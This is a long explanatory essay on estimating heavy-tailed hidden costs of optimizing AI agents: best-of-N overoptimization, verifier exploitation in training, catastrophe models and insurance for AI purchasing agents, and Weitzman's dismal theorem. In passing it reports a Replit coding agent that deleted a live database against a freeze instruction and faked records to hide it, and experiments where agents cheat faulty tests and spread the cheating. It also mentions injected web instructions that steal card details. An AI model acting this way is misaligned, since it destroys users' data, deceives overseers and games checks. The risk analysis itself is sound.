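Such tests are fragile, however. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) scored replies from four language models for toxicity, using 30,000 prompts per model. On the probability scale, the fitted ξ was between 0.9 and 1.2, which suggests a very heavy tail. After converting each probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and raising the threshold, Zhou got values between −0.18 and 0. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, ξ also differed by 0.28 between two versions of one model, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Neither scale measures harm, so the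 light tail on the log-odds scale is not evidence that the harm from toxic replies is light-tailed.

### Experiments on stronger selection

A more direct test is to strengthen the selection and measure what happens to the true value. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Gui and colleagues use the fact that the average true value of the chosen answer is

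∫₀¹ T(u) · N · u^(N−1) du,

where T(u) is the average true value of answers at score rank u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. As N grows, the weight N · u^(N−1) moves toward the top ranks. At N = 64, about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. Selection can only become harmful if T(u) turns downward somewhere, and a downturn confined to the top 1 in 1,000 answers has little effect until N approaches 1,000.

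They applied this to 13 reward models on five public tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all of which involved writing code, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by N = 32. With three other models, including Starling-7B, every increase in N made the result worse. Kwa and colleagues had found that a Starling reward model's scores looked light-tailed on model-written text, so light-tailed scores don't guarantee safe selection.

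Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found larger declines with a small language model and another reward model. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Subtracting a penalty from the score of answers unlike those the model usually writes raised the final accuracies to 81.1% on the mathematics problems and 11.0% on the reasoning tasks. Using the penalty alone, without the reward model, raised accuracy on the reasoning tasks to 22.1%, so the reward model's score was lowering accuracy there.

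Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the strength of selection for each prompt, using a Hill estimate of how the scores are distributed near their maximum. They report better results than methods with a fixed strategy. Their approach needs no information about true values, which is convenient but also a weakness. Gui and colleagues did not test Best-of-Tails, but they tried to predict where limiting N would help. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a measure based only on the spread of the top scores reached 0.36, one that used the true value of top-ranked answers reached 0.98, and ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.97.

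Training can exploit errors in the same way. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small language model had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the automatic checker looked only at the last two digits. The prompts included a wrong answer with the right ending. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% of all its answers were correct.

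Moya and colleagues also proved that nobody can detect this problem from the training record alone, because the prompts, answers and checker's verdicts in it would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. When they audited accepted answers and used the correct labels to adjust the training, accuracy reached 97.2% with every accepted answer audited and 95.2% with a quarter audited. The task had one obvious kind of error, which even a partial audit would find many times.

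### The average hidden cost at high scores

The company therefore needs to estimate the average hidden cost among actions in the top fraction q by proxy score:

M(q) = E[C, given that U is in its top fraction q].

Statisticians call M(q) the marginal expected shortfall. In finance, it measures a bank's average loss on the days when the whole market does worst. Here, it equals the average hidden cost of a quantilizer. Taylor's bound of k/q is the largest value M(q) could take given the overall average, and the real value may be far lower.

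A random audit is an inefficient way to estimate M(q). Suppose the company has records of 50,000 past orders and can investigate 2,000. A random sample would include about 20 of the 500 highest-scoring orders. The company should instead investigate all 500 and sample 1,500 of the rest.

| Orders by score | Number | Audited | Average hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 500 | 500 | $40 |
| Next 9% | 4,500 | 500 | $9 |
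| Remaining 90% | 45,000 | 1,000 | $2 |

The company combines the groups by weighting each by its true size. The average hidden cost is 0.1 × $40 + 0.9 × $9 = $12.10 for the top 10% and about $3 for all orders. The measured average for the top 1% is $40, compared with a bound of $300.

The $40 figure is an estimate, but the $300 figure is guaranteed to hold if the overall average is right. As with rare benefits, the audit can miss rare harms large enough to change the average.

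If the company uses the audit to choose q, the optimizer's curse returns, because the value of q that looks best will look good partly by luck. Gui and colleagues avoid this by choosing a limit on N with one half of the data and measuring its effect on the other half. In the six combinations where the top answers were worse than average, the limit raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points compared with N = 32. A milder rule that sometimes picks lower-ranked answers did about as well.

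### Extrapolating to stricter selection

The company may want to know M(q) for a fraction so small that its records contain only a few such orders. An estimator by Cai, Einmahl, de Haan and Zhou (2015) extends the average from a larger fraction q₀:

M(q) ≈ M(q₀) · (q₀/q)^ξ.

Here ξ is the shape parameter of the hidden cost among all orders, so the company must weight the audited orders by group size when it estimates ξ. The formula applies if ξ is between 0 and 1 and the largest hidden costs tend to occur at the highest scores. As ξ approaches 1, the estimate approaches the worst case, in which M(q) grows in proportion to 1/q.

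Suppose the company extrapolates from the top 1% of orders, which average $40, to the top 0.01%. With ξ = 0.6, the average for the top 0.01% is $40 × 100^0.6, or about $630. If the 95% interval for ξ runs from 0.3 to 0.9, as in the earlier audit example, that average could be anywhere from about $160 to $2,500.

High scores and high costs may be associated without their extremes usually coinciding. Cai and Musta (2017), in *Estimation of the marginal expected shortfall under asymptotic independence*, describe this with a coefficient η. The chance that an order is in the top fraction p for both score and hidden cost falls roughly as p^(1/η). If η = 1, a fixed share of the highest-scoring orders are also among the most harmful, however small p is. If η is between 0.5 and 1, that share shrinks to zero, but more slowly than it would if score and cost were independent. The formula then becomes

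M(q) ≈ M(q₀) · (q₀/q)^(ξ + 1 − 1/η),

provided the exponent is positive. With ξ = 0.6 and η = 0.75, the exponent drops from 0.6 to 0.27, and the estimate for the top 0.01% drops from $630 to about $140.

Cai and Musta tested this on 9,605 days of rainfall at two Dutch weather stations 32 kilometres apart, and estimated ξ at 0.326 and η at 0.835. They expect 41.6 millimetres of rain at Cabauw on a day when rainfall in Rotterdam exceeds its 50-year level, and 45.5 millimetres when it exceeds its 100-year level. The increase is 9%, but it would be 25% if η were 1. They also cite an earlier estimate of 0.108 for the ξ of Dutch rainfall. With that value and the same η, the exponent would be negative and the method would not apply. The extrapolation therefore depends heavily on ξ and η, which are both uncertain.

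*Marginal expected shortfall inference under multivariate regular variation* (Padoan, Rizzelli and Schiavone, 2023) gives an estimator for when the ranking variable is the sum of several losses. It uses the average share of the total that each loss contributes in extreme cases, and it was more accurate than the 2015 estimators in the paper's simulations. The proxy score is also a sum, U* + C, but the method requires parts that are never negative and have comparable tails, so the company cannot use it if hidden costs follow a power law and true values do not.

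### Actions that no audit reaches

An audit of past orders can also estimate the average hidden cost of a different strategy S by importance sampling, which weights each order a by S(a)/D(a). But if S picks an order that the buyers never placed, the audit has no record of that order to weight. The same limit applies to language models. Hsu and colleagues' bound on the loss from selection includes a coverage term, which grows when the original model seldom writes the best answers. Gui and colleagues likewise proved that no finite set of answers can show that selection stays safe at larger values of N than the set contains.

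A search can find outputs that sampling would never produce. Kwa and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly changes tokens to raise the score, and the best sequence it found for Starling had a probability of about 1 in 10⁵⁸² under the base model. Its score was only moderately high, so the search revealed no heavy tail in this case, but an audit of ordinary text could not have established that in advance.

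Using the agent can also change which actions are available. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a service that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift toward what they have already seen. The designers' test underestimated this shift. Across 100,000 versions of the service, the test score correlated at 0.8 with the true result, yet the version with the best test score had a true result of 986, while the best true result was 56,539. Sellers may adapt to a purchasing agent in a similar way, by making worse parts to reach the lowest price, and orders from before the agent existed would not show this.

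The company can extend its evidence by inspecting orders that the agent proposes but does not place. Because the agent itself chooses these orders, they include offers that no buyer would have accepted. But the inspection covers only the current agent at its current level of search, and only sellers who have not yet adapted to it.

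## Building a catastrophe model of AI losses

Insurers have long estimated losses from events that are missing from their records. A city may have grown tenfold since its last major earthquake, so the damage from that earthquake is a poor basis for estimating losses from the next one. Insurers therefore simulate thousands of possible events and calculate what each would cost today, instead of only fitting a curve to past losses. Karen Clark, who runs a modelling firm, told Global Reinsurance that the industry invented catastrophe models for rare, severe events with little historical data. Large AI losses are also rare and severe, and there is little historical data on them.

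### The parts of a catastrophe model

The Lloyd's Market Association's *Catastrophe Modelling Guidance for Non-Catastrophe Modellers* (2013), written for the Lloyd's of London insurance market, divides a catastrophe model into four parts. The exposure part lists the assets an event could damage and their value. The hazard part gives the conditions, such as wind speed, at each location during a simulated event. The vulnerability part uses curves from engineering studies or past experience to convert those conditions into the share of value lost. The financial part applies deductibles and limits to work out who pays.

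| Part | Hurricane | Purchasing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Path and wind speed | A faulty update, hidden instructions on a web page, a score that rewards counterfeits |
| Exposure | Buildings and their values | Companies that use the agent, its permissions, and the money and data it can reach |
| Vulnerability | Share of a building's value lost at a given wind speed | Harm once the agent fails, given the backups, the inspections and the time until somebody notices |
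| Financial terms | Deductibles and limits | Spending caps, refunds, liability law and insurance terms |

Trout and colleagues divide the hazards into failures of reliability, alignment and security, and failures that arise when many agents interact. Their example of an alignment failure is a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database after its user had told it to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. The hidden cost of strong optimization belongs mostly under alignment, because it can arise even when nothing has malfunctioned.

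Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 delivery companies whose purchasing agents all run on the same AI model, and each company spends $50,000 a week on parts. In one simulated event, a faulty update sends 2% of this spending to fraudulent sellers for a week. The exposure is $50 million, and the companies lose $1 million because the parts they paid for never arrive. If each company loses $1,000 and has a $400 deductible, the insurer pays $600,000. The harm is still $1 million, so a model of hidden costs should record the loss both before and after applying financial terms such as the deductible.

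### The event table

The main output is an event loss table, which lists each simulated event with its loss. In the example below, the yearly rates are invented and each event affects all 1,000 customers.

| Event | Yearly rate | Loss ($ million) | Rate × loss | Chance of at least one loss this large in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders go to fraudulent sellers | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 46% |
| A web page steals card details | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 12% |
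| Agents delete stock databases | 0.02 | 100 | 2 | 2.4% |
| Counterfeit brake pads cause crashes | 0.004 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |

An annual rate of 0.02 means that an event happens once in 50 years on average. If events occur independently at constant rates, the chance of at least one loss of a given size or larger in a year is 1 − e^(−r), where r is the combined annual rate of events that large. For losses of $100 million or more, r = 0.02 + 0.004 = 0.024, and the chance is 2.4%. *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses the same structure, a compound Poisson process, as a simple model of AI catastrophes.

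Plotting the last column against the loss gives an exceedance curve. Insurers draw one curve for the largest single event in a year and another for the year's total. The chance of a single loss of $20 million or more is 2.4%, but the chance that the year's total reaches $20 million is 2.8%, because two thefts of card details in the same year could add up to that amount.

The expected yearly loss is $7.5 million, and the rarest event accounts for $4 million of it. Yet 54% of years have no loss, and 88% have a loss below the average. The expected shortfall, or average loss, for the worst 1% of years is about $470 million, about $400 million of which comes from the rarest event. The Lloyd's guide recommends this tail average because it is more stable than a single point on the curve, but warns that it relies on the tail of the model, "where models will always be fairly weak".

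The expected loss is therefore very sensitive to the rate that is hardest to know. If the rate of the brake-pad event is wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the expected loss could be as low as $4.3 million or as high as $23.5 million. It would take many years of loss records to correct such an error. Under the table's rates, the chance of a decade without a loss of $100 million or more is 79%. If the two largest events were five times as frequent, the chance would still be 30%.

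Simulating more years doesn't help with this. Verisk, which sells catastrophe models, points out in *Modeling Insured Catastrophe Losses* that one quiet year means little against its catalogue of 100,000 simulated years. But 100,000 years simulated from the table would include about 400 brake-pad events only because the modeller set the rate at 0.004 a year.

The table also has a heavy tail, even though it contains only four losses. At each step the loss grows tenfold and the rate falls by a factor of five, as in a power law with ξ = 1.43, which is similar to the values for cyber incidents. The next event in the pattern would cost $10 billion at a rate of 0.0008 and add $8 million to the expected loss, more than the four in the table combined. The expected loss of $7.5 million is finite because the table stops at $1 billion, so the modeller needs a reason for stopping there.

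Finally, the rates depend on how strongly the agents optimize. Suppose the table describes agents that imitate human buyers, and a single order is enough to start each event. Quantilizers with q = 0.1 that place the same number of orders could then raise each rate at most tenfold, so their expected loss would be at most $75 million. Like Taylor's bound, this limit doesn't cover unrestricted optimizers or harms that depend on a combination of orders.

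### Variation within one event

The table gives each event's average loss, but the actual loss may differ a lot. Deleted stock databases might cost $50 million nine times in ten, when the backups work, and $550 million the tenth time, when they don't. The average is still $100 million.

Suppose a second insurer agrees to pay whatever part of an event's loss exceeds $200 million. The database event would cost this insurer $350 million one time in ten, which adds 0.02 × 0.1 × $350 million = $0.7 million to its expected yearly payments. A calculation that used only the event's average loss would miss this amount, because the average doesn't exceed $200 million. The guide includes this puzzle in its frequently asked questions.

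The variation also changes the exceedance curve. The chance of a loss of $500 million or more rises from 0.4% to 0.6%, while the chance of a loss of $100 million or more falls from 2.4% to 0.6%. The expected yearly loss stays at $7.5 million, but it would be infinite if the loss within an event had an infinite mean, no matter how rare the event was.

### Many users of one model

The insurer's risk in this example comes mainly from customers' losses coinciding. Each of the 1,000 customers has an expected loss of $7,500 a year, so the expected total is $7.5 million whether or not the losses coincide. When every event hits all customers together, the standard deviation of the total is $65 million. If the same events hit customers independently at the same rates, it would be only about $2 million. About four customers a year would then suffer the $1 million crash loss, and the insurer could plan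 for that.

*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) applies the same reasoning to companies that sell AI subscriptions, whose costs depend on how much their customers use. If users are independent, the standard deviation of the total cost relative to its average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of users n grows. But with a correlation of only 0.01 between customers' losses, the standard deviation in the example would be $6.8 million, more than three times the figure for independent losses, and adding customers would do little to reduce it relative to the average.

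Real AI systems have many shared points of failure. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers of AI models account for over 80% of business deployments, and three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing services that agents run on. A flaw in a popular application or in a common protocol for connecting agents to tools could also affect many users at once, as could a court ruling that expands liability. In 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the company withdrew it about a week later.

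Some features of the market reduce the overlap. Providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup helps when a model goes offline, but it helps less when a model keeps running and buys bad parts unnoticed, because nobody knows to switch.

The cost of a shared failure can be hard to establish even after it happens. Estimates of the losses from one technology provider's outage in November 2025 ranged from $5 billion to $15 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*.

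### Failures that spread between agents

Agents can also fail together because they read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and told them not to write code just to pass it. In one of 17 experiments, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that were honest.

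Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% after three rounds. Whether an agent had a cheating neighbour depended partly on how the cheating had spread, so exposure might not explain the whole gap between 44% and 2%. But exposure also increased cheating in smaller experiments in which Vaid controlled what the agents saw.

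In another experiment, catching cheats was not enough to stop agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat went on to cheat, even though the cheat they saw was nearly always labelled as rejected.

The result may not carry over to other work, because all the tasks involved programming and the network experiment used a single model. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in the team experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Still, a catastrophe model that takes its failure rate from tests of single agents could greatly underestimate how often teams fail.

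Failures that spread can produce a heavy tail even if each one does the same small amount of harm. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. If R is below 1, an initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) failures, counting itself, which is 2 when R = 0.5 and 10 when R = 0.9. In the standard model of such chains, the total follows a power law with ξ = 2 when R reaches 1, so its mean is infinite unless the chain runs out of agents. Vaid's experiments suggest that warnings lower R, but they don't give its value for agents in ordinary use. Trout and colleagues propose a stronger measure, automatic circuit breakers that isolate groups of agents when their behaviour becomes abnormal.

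### What insurers and modellers do about AI

As of 2026, insurers mostly limit their AI losses through contract terms instead of modelling them. Trout and colleagues, whose report comes from a company that insures AI agents, write that insurers mainly do this by excluding some shared failures and keeping policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mainly public descriptions rather than signed contracts. None of the products covered losses that build up across many insurers when a shared AI model fails.

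*Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot*, by Gen Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), shows how a contract can cap an insurer's payments for such losses without estimating their probability. In its invented example, an insurer has 10,000 cyber policies with a limit of $2 million each, and 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant. If a hidden flaw in the assistant affects all 4,000, the insurer could owe $8 billion. A limit of $100,000 per policy for shared software failures would reduce the most it could owe to $400 million, about 2.7 times the yearly premiums, but would not reduce the harm.

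When insurers try to rank AI events, they rely largely on opinion. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026) has published a list of scenarios that ranges from AI missing a defect in an aircraft to a general failure of automated vehicles. It surveyed its members about these scenarios in 2025 because it lacked claims data. It received 144 responses, and only four scenarios had enough to analyse. The association rated each scenario's plausibility and size from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two. Mistaken professional advice ranked highest, with 10.7 out of 25. Such scores can help insurers decide which events to study, but the ratings don't measure frequency or dollar losses, so the scores can't replace the rates and losses in an event table.

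Lloyd's asks the insurers in its market for detailed forecasts of catastrophe losses. Its instructions, *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2026), allow event loss tables for natural catastrophes and require estimates for four cyber scenarios. They include no scenario named for AI, but an insurer could report an AI scenario under a heading for the two most important accumulations of risk that the other scenarios leave out.

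Modelling firms have become more concerned about shared AI failures. At a 2025 meeting, the broker Guy Carpenter reported that the cyber-model vendors CyberCube and Cyence agreed that companies did not yet depend on AI enough to make it a single point of failure (*AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, Actuarial Review). A year later, *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a CyberCube publication by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, listed AI supply chain failures as one of six families of events and among the most systemic. CyberCube sells risk models, so it benefits from demand for new ones. Its framework classifies events but does not estimate how often they would happen or how large the losses would be.

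CyberCube also finds exposure data hard to get, because an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what for. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise concludes that insurers can't see which models their customers run or for which tasks. For the purchasing agents, an insurer would need to know whether an agent can only suggest orders or can also pay for them, because the same failure could cause a loss many times larger if the agent can pay.

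### No physics of AI failure

A storm model can simulate hurricanes that have never happened because the laws of physics limit how hurricanes behave. Verisk's *AI in Catastrophe Modeling* describes physics as the core of the company's models, supported by engineering research and claims data. Models of AI failures have no similar foundation. Leung and colleagues note that a hurricane has an outside trigger and a measurable intensity, while the failure of a shared AI model may have neither. A storm also damages a limited area over a few days. AI failures lack such clear boundaries, according to Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

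Trout and colleagues cite nuclear power as an encouraging precedent. They report that by the 1970s insurers rated nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy despite very little data, partly because the insurers invested in engineers and on-site inspections. But the physics of a reactor is known and the reactor changes little from year to year, whereas a new AI model can fail in ways its predecessor did not.

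Building storm models also takes judgement. According to the 2013 guide, one vendor estimated hurricane rates only from years when the Atlantic was warm, while another blended several academic forecasts. Both vendors could compare their rates with hurricane records going back to about 1850, but nobody has a comparable record for AI.

The lack of physics weakens the estimates of event rates far more than the rest of the model. The van company can list its agent's permissions, count the companies that use the same software, and test in a copy of its system how long a failure would go unnoticed and whether the backups work. So it can defend its estimate of an event's cost better than its estimate of the event's frequency. Without defensible rates, the event table becomes a set of stress scenarios.

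The table can still help with decisions that don't depend on exact rates. Suppose half of the insurer's 1,000 customers switch to a second AI model that fails at the same rates as the first but independently of it. Each type of event then happens twice as often and costs half as much. The expected loss stays at $7.5 million, but the standard deviation falls from $65 million to $46 million, and the chance of a year with losses of $1 billion or more falls from 1 in 250 to about 1 in 30,000. The standard deviation would fall by the same proportion if all the rates were five times higher. An attack that worked on both models would remove much of this benefit.

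## Allowing for harms that are missing from the model

An event table includes only the events its modeller thought of, so the expected loss of $7.5 million a year for the purchasing agents leaves out every other kind of failure. Insurers call this gap non-modelled risk, and they took it much more seriously after one year of disasters.

### Losses that no model contained

*Catastrophe Modelling and Climate Change* (Lloyd's, 2014) reports that natural catastrophes cost insurers more than $127 billion in 2011, a record at the time. Insurers had well-established models of Japanese earthquakes when the Tohoku earthquake struck that March. But Latchman (2014), of the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, points out that none of the widely available models included damage from a tsunami set off by an earthquake. When floods hit Thailand later that year, no commercial model of Thai floods existed.

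In 2014 the Association of British Insurers published a guide to non-modelled risk. According to Carrier Management, the guide defines this as any potential catastrophe loss that a company's existing models do not explicitly cover, and sorts such risks into four groups. The table adds invented examples for the purchasing agents.

| What the model leaves out | Example for purchasing agents |
|---|---|
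| A region or peril, such as Thai floods | Agents buy stolen parts, a failure that is not in the event table |
| A secondary effect, such as a tsunami | Deleted stock databases keep vans off the road, and medicines arrive late |
| A class of business | A hospital starts using the agent to buy equipment |
| A type of cover | The table counts repairs but not lost income |

The guide describes four ways to put numbers on these gaps: expert judgement, statistics, geospatial analysis and extended use of existing models. A geospatial analysis might add up the value of all insured buildings inside a mapped flood zone. For AI agents, an insurer could similarly add up the exposure of every customer that uses the same software component. This shows how much one event could cost, but not how often it would happen. Most of these methods also work only after somebody has identified the gap, though statistics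 can help a little with gaps nobody has identified. If a tenth of past losses came from events outside the model, the insurer could add a similar share to its forecast, assuming that future surprises will be about as large as past ones.

*Principle 2* of Lloyd's rules requires insurers in its market to keep a "materially complete" picture of their catastrophe risk. For 2027, Lloyd's wants them to report natural catastrophe losses that fall outside its own model as a separate item. They must also describe in writing the two extra scenarios they choose. Another test raises the losses from an insurer's most important region and peril, other than US windstorms, by 25%. Adding 25% to the losses in the event table would raise the expected loss by only $1.9 million, whereas adding the next event in the table's pattern, a $10 billion loss, would raise it by $8 million.

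One of the Lloyd's rules limits the tail directly. For insurers with their own models, claims after reinsurance at the level expected once in 500 years may not exceed 135% of those expected once in 200 years. Under a simple Pareto tail this ratio is 2.5^ξ, so the rule allows a ξ of up to about 0.33. A ξ of 1.39, as estimated for commercial banking, would give a ratio of 3.6. Insurers can meet the rule through policy limits and reinsurance, which shift the largest losses to others without reducing them.

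Lloyd's reports in *Non-Natural Catastrophe Exposure Management* (2024) that insurers' estimates for catastrophes with human causes, such as cyberattacks, rely heavily on expert judgement because so few of these catastrophes have happened. The best insurers still make an estimate when data is missing. They write down their assumptions, have other experts challenge them and test how much the result changes when the assumptions change.

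According to Insurance Day's *Culture shift needed to benefit fully from new catastrophe modelling technologies*, the 2014 guide treats the uncertainty in a model's own output as a matter of validation, not as non-modelled risk. This leaves out an important source of error, because a model can include the right event and still give it a badly wrong probability.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

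Suppose a careful study puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a million. This is the risk if the study's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability as

P(X) = P(X given A) · P(A) + P(X given not A) · P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the risk is 1 in 100 when it is wrong, the total is

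0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. Ten of the eleven come from the possibility of error. A more refined study that lowered the computed risk to 1 in a billion would reduce the total only to about 10 in a million.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the true error rate should be higher. The same paper cites a sample of papers from two leading journals in which about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

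To estimate the chance of error for a particular study, they split the argument into its background theory, its model of the case and its calculations:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) · P(model adequate, given the theory) · P(calculations correct).

For a test of the purchasing agent, the model is adequate only if the test environment resembles the real one closely enough. If the three probabilities are 99.9%, 95% and 99%, the argument has about a 6% chance of being flawed, mostly because the test environment may differ too much from the real one.

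The true risk may be higher or lower than a study's figure. If the computed risk is 30%, an error could easily go either way, but if it is 1 in a million, almost any other value is higher, so allowing for error raises the total. No argument is ever certain, but Ord and colleagues argue that an independent second argument can reduce the remaining doubt. If two independent studies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million, and the added risk in the example falls from 10 in a million to 1 in 100 million. Two tests that use the same AI judge are not independent, because an error by the judge could make both wrong.

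The risk given a flawed argument is the hardest part to estimate. If it is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the total rises from 11 to about 101 in a million, and little data could help choose between the two. The formula is therefore more useful for showing when a low estimate deserves little trust than for producing a better one. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to courts judging hazardous experiments. It cites a physicist's remarks about probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which are far smaller than the chance of a mistake in any human calculation.

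The same reasoning applies to the shape of a tail. Suppose an analyst uses the exponential distribution from the first section, with a mean of 1, but allows a 1% chance that the Pareto distribution with the same mean is correct. The probability of a cost above 2 stays near 13.5%, but the probability of a cost above 20 rises from 2 in a billion to about 6 in a million, a 3,000-fold increase. For large enough costs, the estimated probability depends almost entirely on the heaviest tail the analyst considers possible, even if that tail is unlikely to be correct.

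### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

For new kinds of incident, at least, records can replace some of the guesswork. Suppose a database holds 500 incidents sorted by type, and 40 of them are the only incident of their type. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is

40/500 = 8%.

The mathematician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It works because we can treat a randomly chosen incident from the 500 as the newest. That incident would have been a surprise only if no other incident shared its type, which is true for 40 of the 500, or 8%. If another 20 types appear exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 11% for the chance that the next incident is of a new type.

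The result depends on how finely the company sorts its incidents. If every brand of counterfeit brake pad counts as a separate type, nearly every incident will be the first of its kind. If all counterfeits count as one type, the estimate could be close to zero. The company should choose types that match the rows of its event table, so that any new type is an event missing from the table.

The method also assumes that future incidents come from the same mix as past ones. An agent that has just become able to sign contracts can fail in ways that no earlier incident could have revealed, so the true chance of a new type may be well above 8%.

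Even a correct figure of 8%, like a failure rate from red teaming, doesn't measure severity. The company could look up how much harm each known type did when it first appeared, but those amounts are a sample like any other, and the tail is just as hard to estimate from them.

### When the spread is uncertain

An analyst can also have the right list of events and the right type of curve, and still underestimate the tail because the curve's spread is uncertain. The economist Martin Weitzman built an influential argument about climate change on this problem. In Weitzman (2009), *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, a quantity follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ but an unknown standard deviation s. The analyst begins with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of s seems before any data arrive. Weitzman makes it proportional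 to s^(−k). After n observations with sample variance v, the predicted density of the next outcome y is proportional to

(1 + (y − μ)²/(nv))^(−(n + k)/2).

This is a Student t distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has power-law tails. It arises because the prediction averages over many bell curves, some narrow and some wide, and the wide ones supply nearly all the extreme outcomes. With k = 1 it has n degrees of freedom, and its ξ is 1/n. (Weitzman gives the degrees of freedom as n + k, but the formula implies n + k − 1.)

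The table compares predictions when the measured standard deviation is the same in each row.

| What the analyst knows | Chance of exceeding the mean by 5 standard deviations | By 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The exact spread | 3 in 10 million | 8 in 10²⁴ |
| 100 observations | 1.2 in a million | 5 in 10¹⁷ |
| 10 observations | 2.7 in 10,000 | 8 in 10 million |

With ten observations ξ is only 0.1, so the predicted average is finite. The effect is much stronger if the normal quantity is the logarithm of a loss, so that losses are lognormal. The average loss is then e^(s²/2) times the median, or about 270,000 times for s = 5 and about 5 × 10²¹ times for s = 10. With ten observations and k = 1, the chance that s exceeds some high value falls only about 1,000-fold each time that value doubles. At high s the average grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the predicted average loss is infinite.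 More data raise the value of s at which this starts but can't prevent it, because with n observations the chance falls by a factor of 2^n per doubling, and e^(s²/2) eventually grows by more than that.

A lognormal with a known spread has a finite mean, so the infinite mean here comes entirely from uncertainty about the spread.

### The dismal theorem

In Weitzman's climate model, the logarithm of future consumption, net of climate damage, is normally distributed. People value an extra dollar more when they are poor. Economists commonly assume that its value is proportional to consumption^(−η), where η measures risk aversion and is often set at about 2. This value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. With a Student t distribution for the logarithm, the average value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite, however many observations the analyst has.

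To avoid relying on the infinity, Weitzman puts a floor under consumption and ties it to a parameter λ, which is like the value of a statistical life, but for civilization. It measures how much consumption society would give up to reduce its risk of ending. His dismal theorem is that, for any fixed amount of data, the average value of an extra unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ does. If λ is fixed and data accumulate, that average settles at its true value. The result therefore depends on how plentiful the data are relative to λ, and nobody knows what λ should be.

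In a simple example of Weitzman's, society faces a catastrophe with probability p = 0.005, and η is 2. The share of consumption worth giving up to avoid the catastrophe is 1 − 1/(1 + pλ).

| λ | Lowest possible consumption, as a share of today's | Share worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

All three floors describe almost total ruin, yet the answer ranges from a third of consumption to nearly all of it.

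The theorem matters less where the possible damage has a known limit or affects only a small part of what society owns. Weitzman names two kinds of knowledge that thin the tail. Astronomers have plenty of data on asteroid orbits and past impacts, and evolution gives a prior reason to doubt that genetically modified crops will overrun wild plants. He argues that climate change lacks both kinds. He lists runaway computer systems among other possible catastrophes, but considers climate change more worrying than any of them.

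### Nordhaus and Pindyck on the cap

The economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, and he developed his objections in a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010). The theorem requires the harm of losing consumption to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of an impact were 10^(−1,000,000), whereas real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them costs too much.

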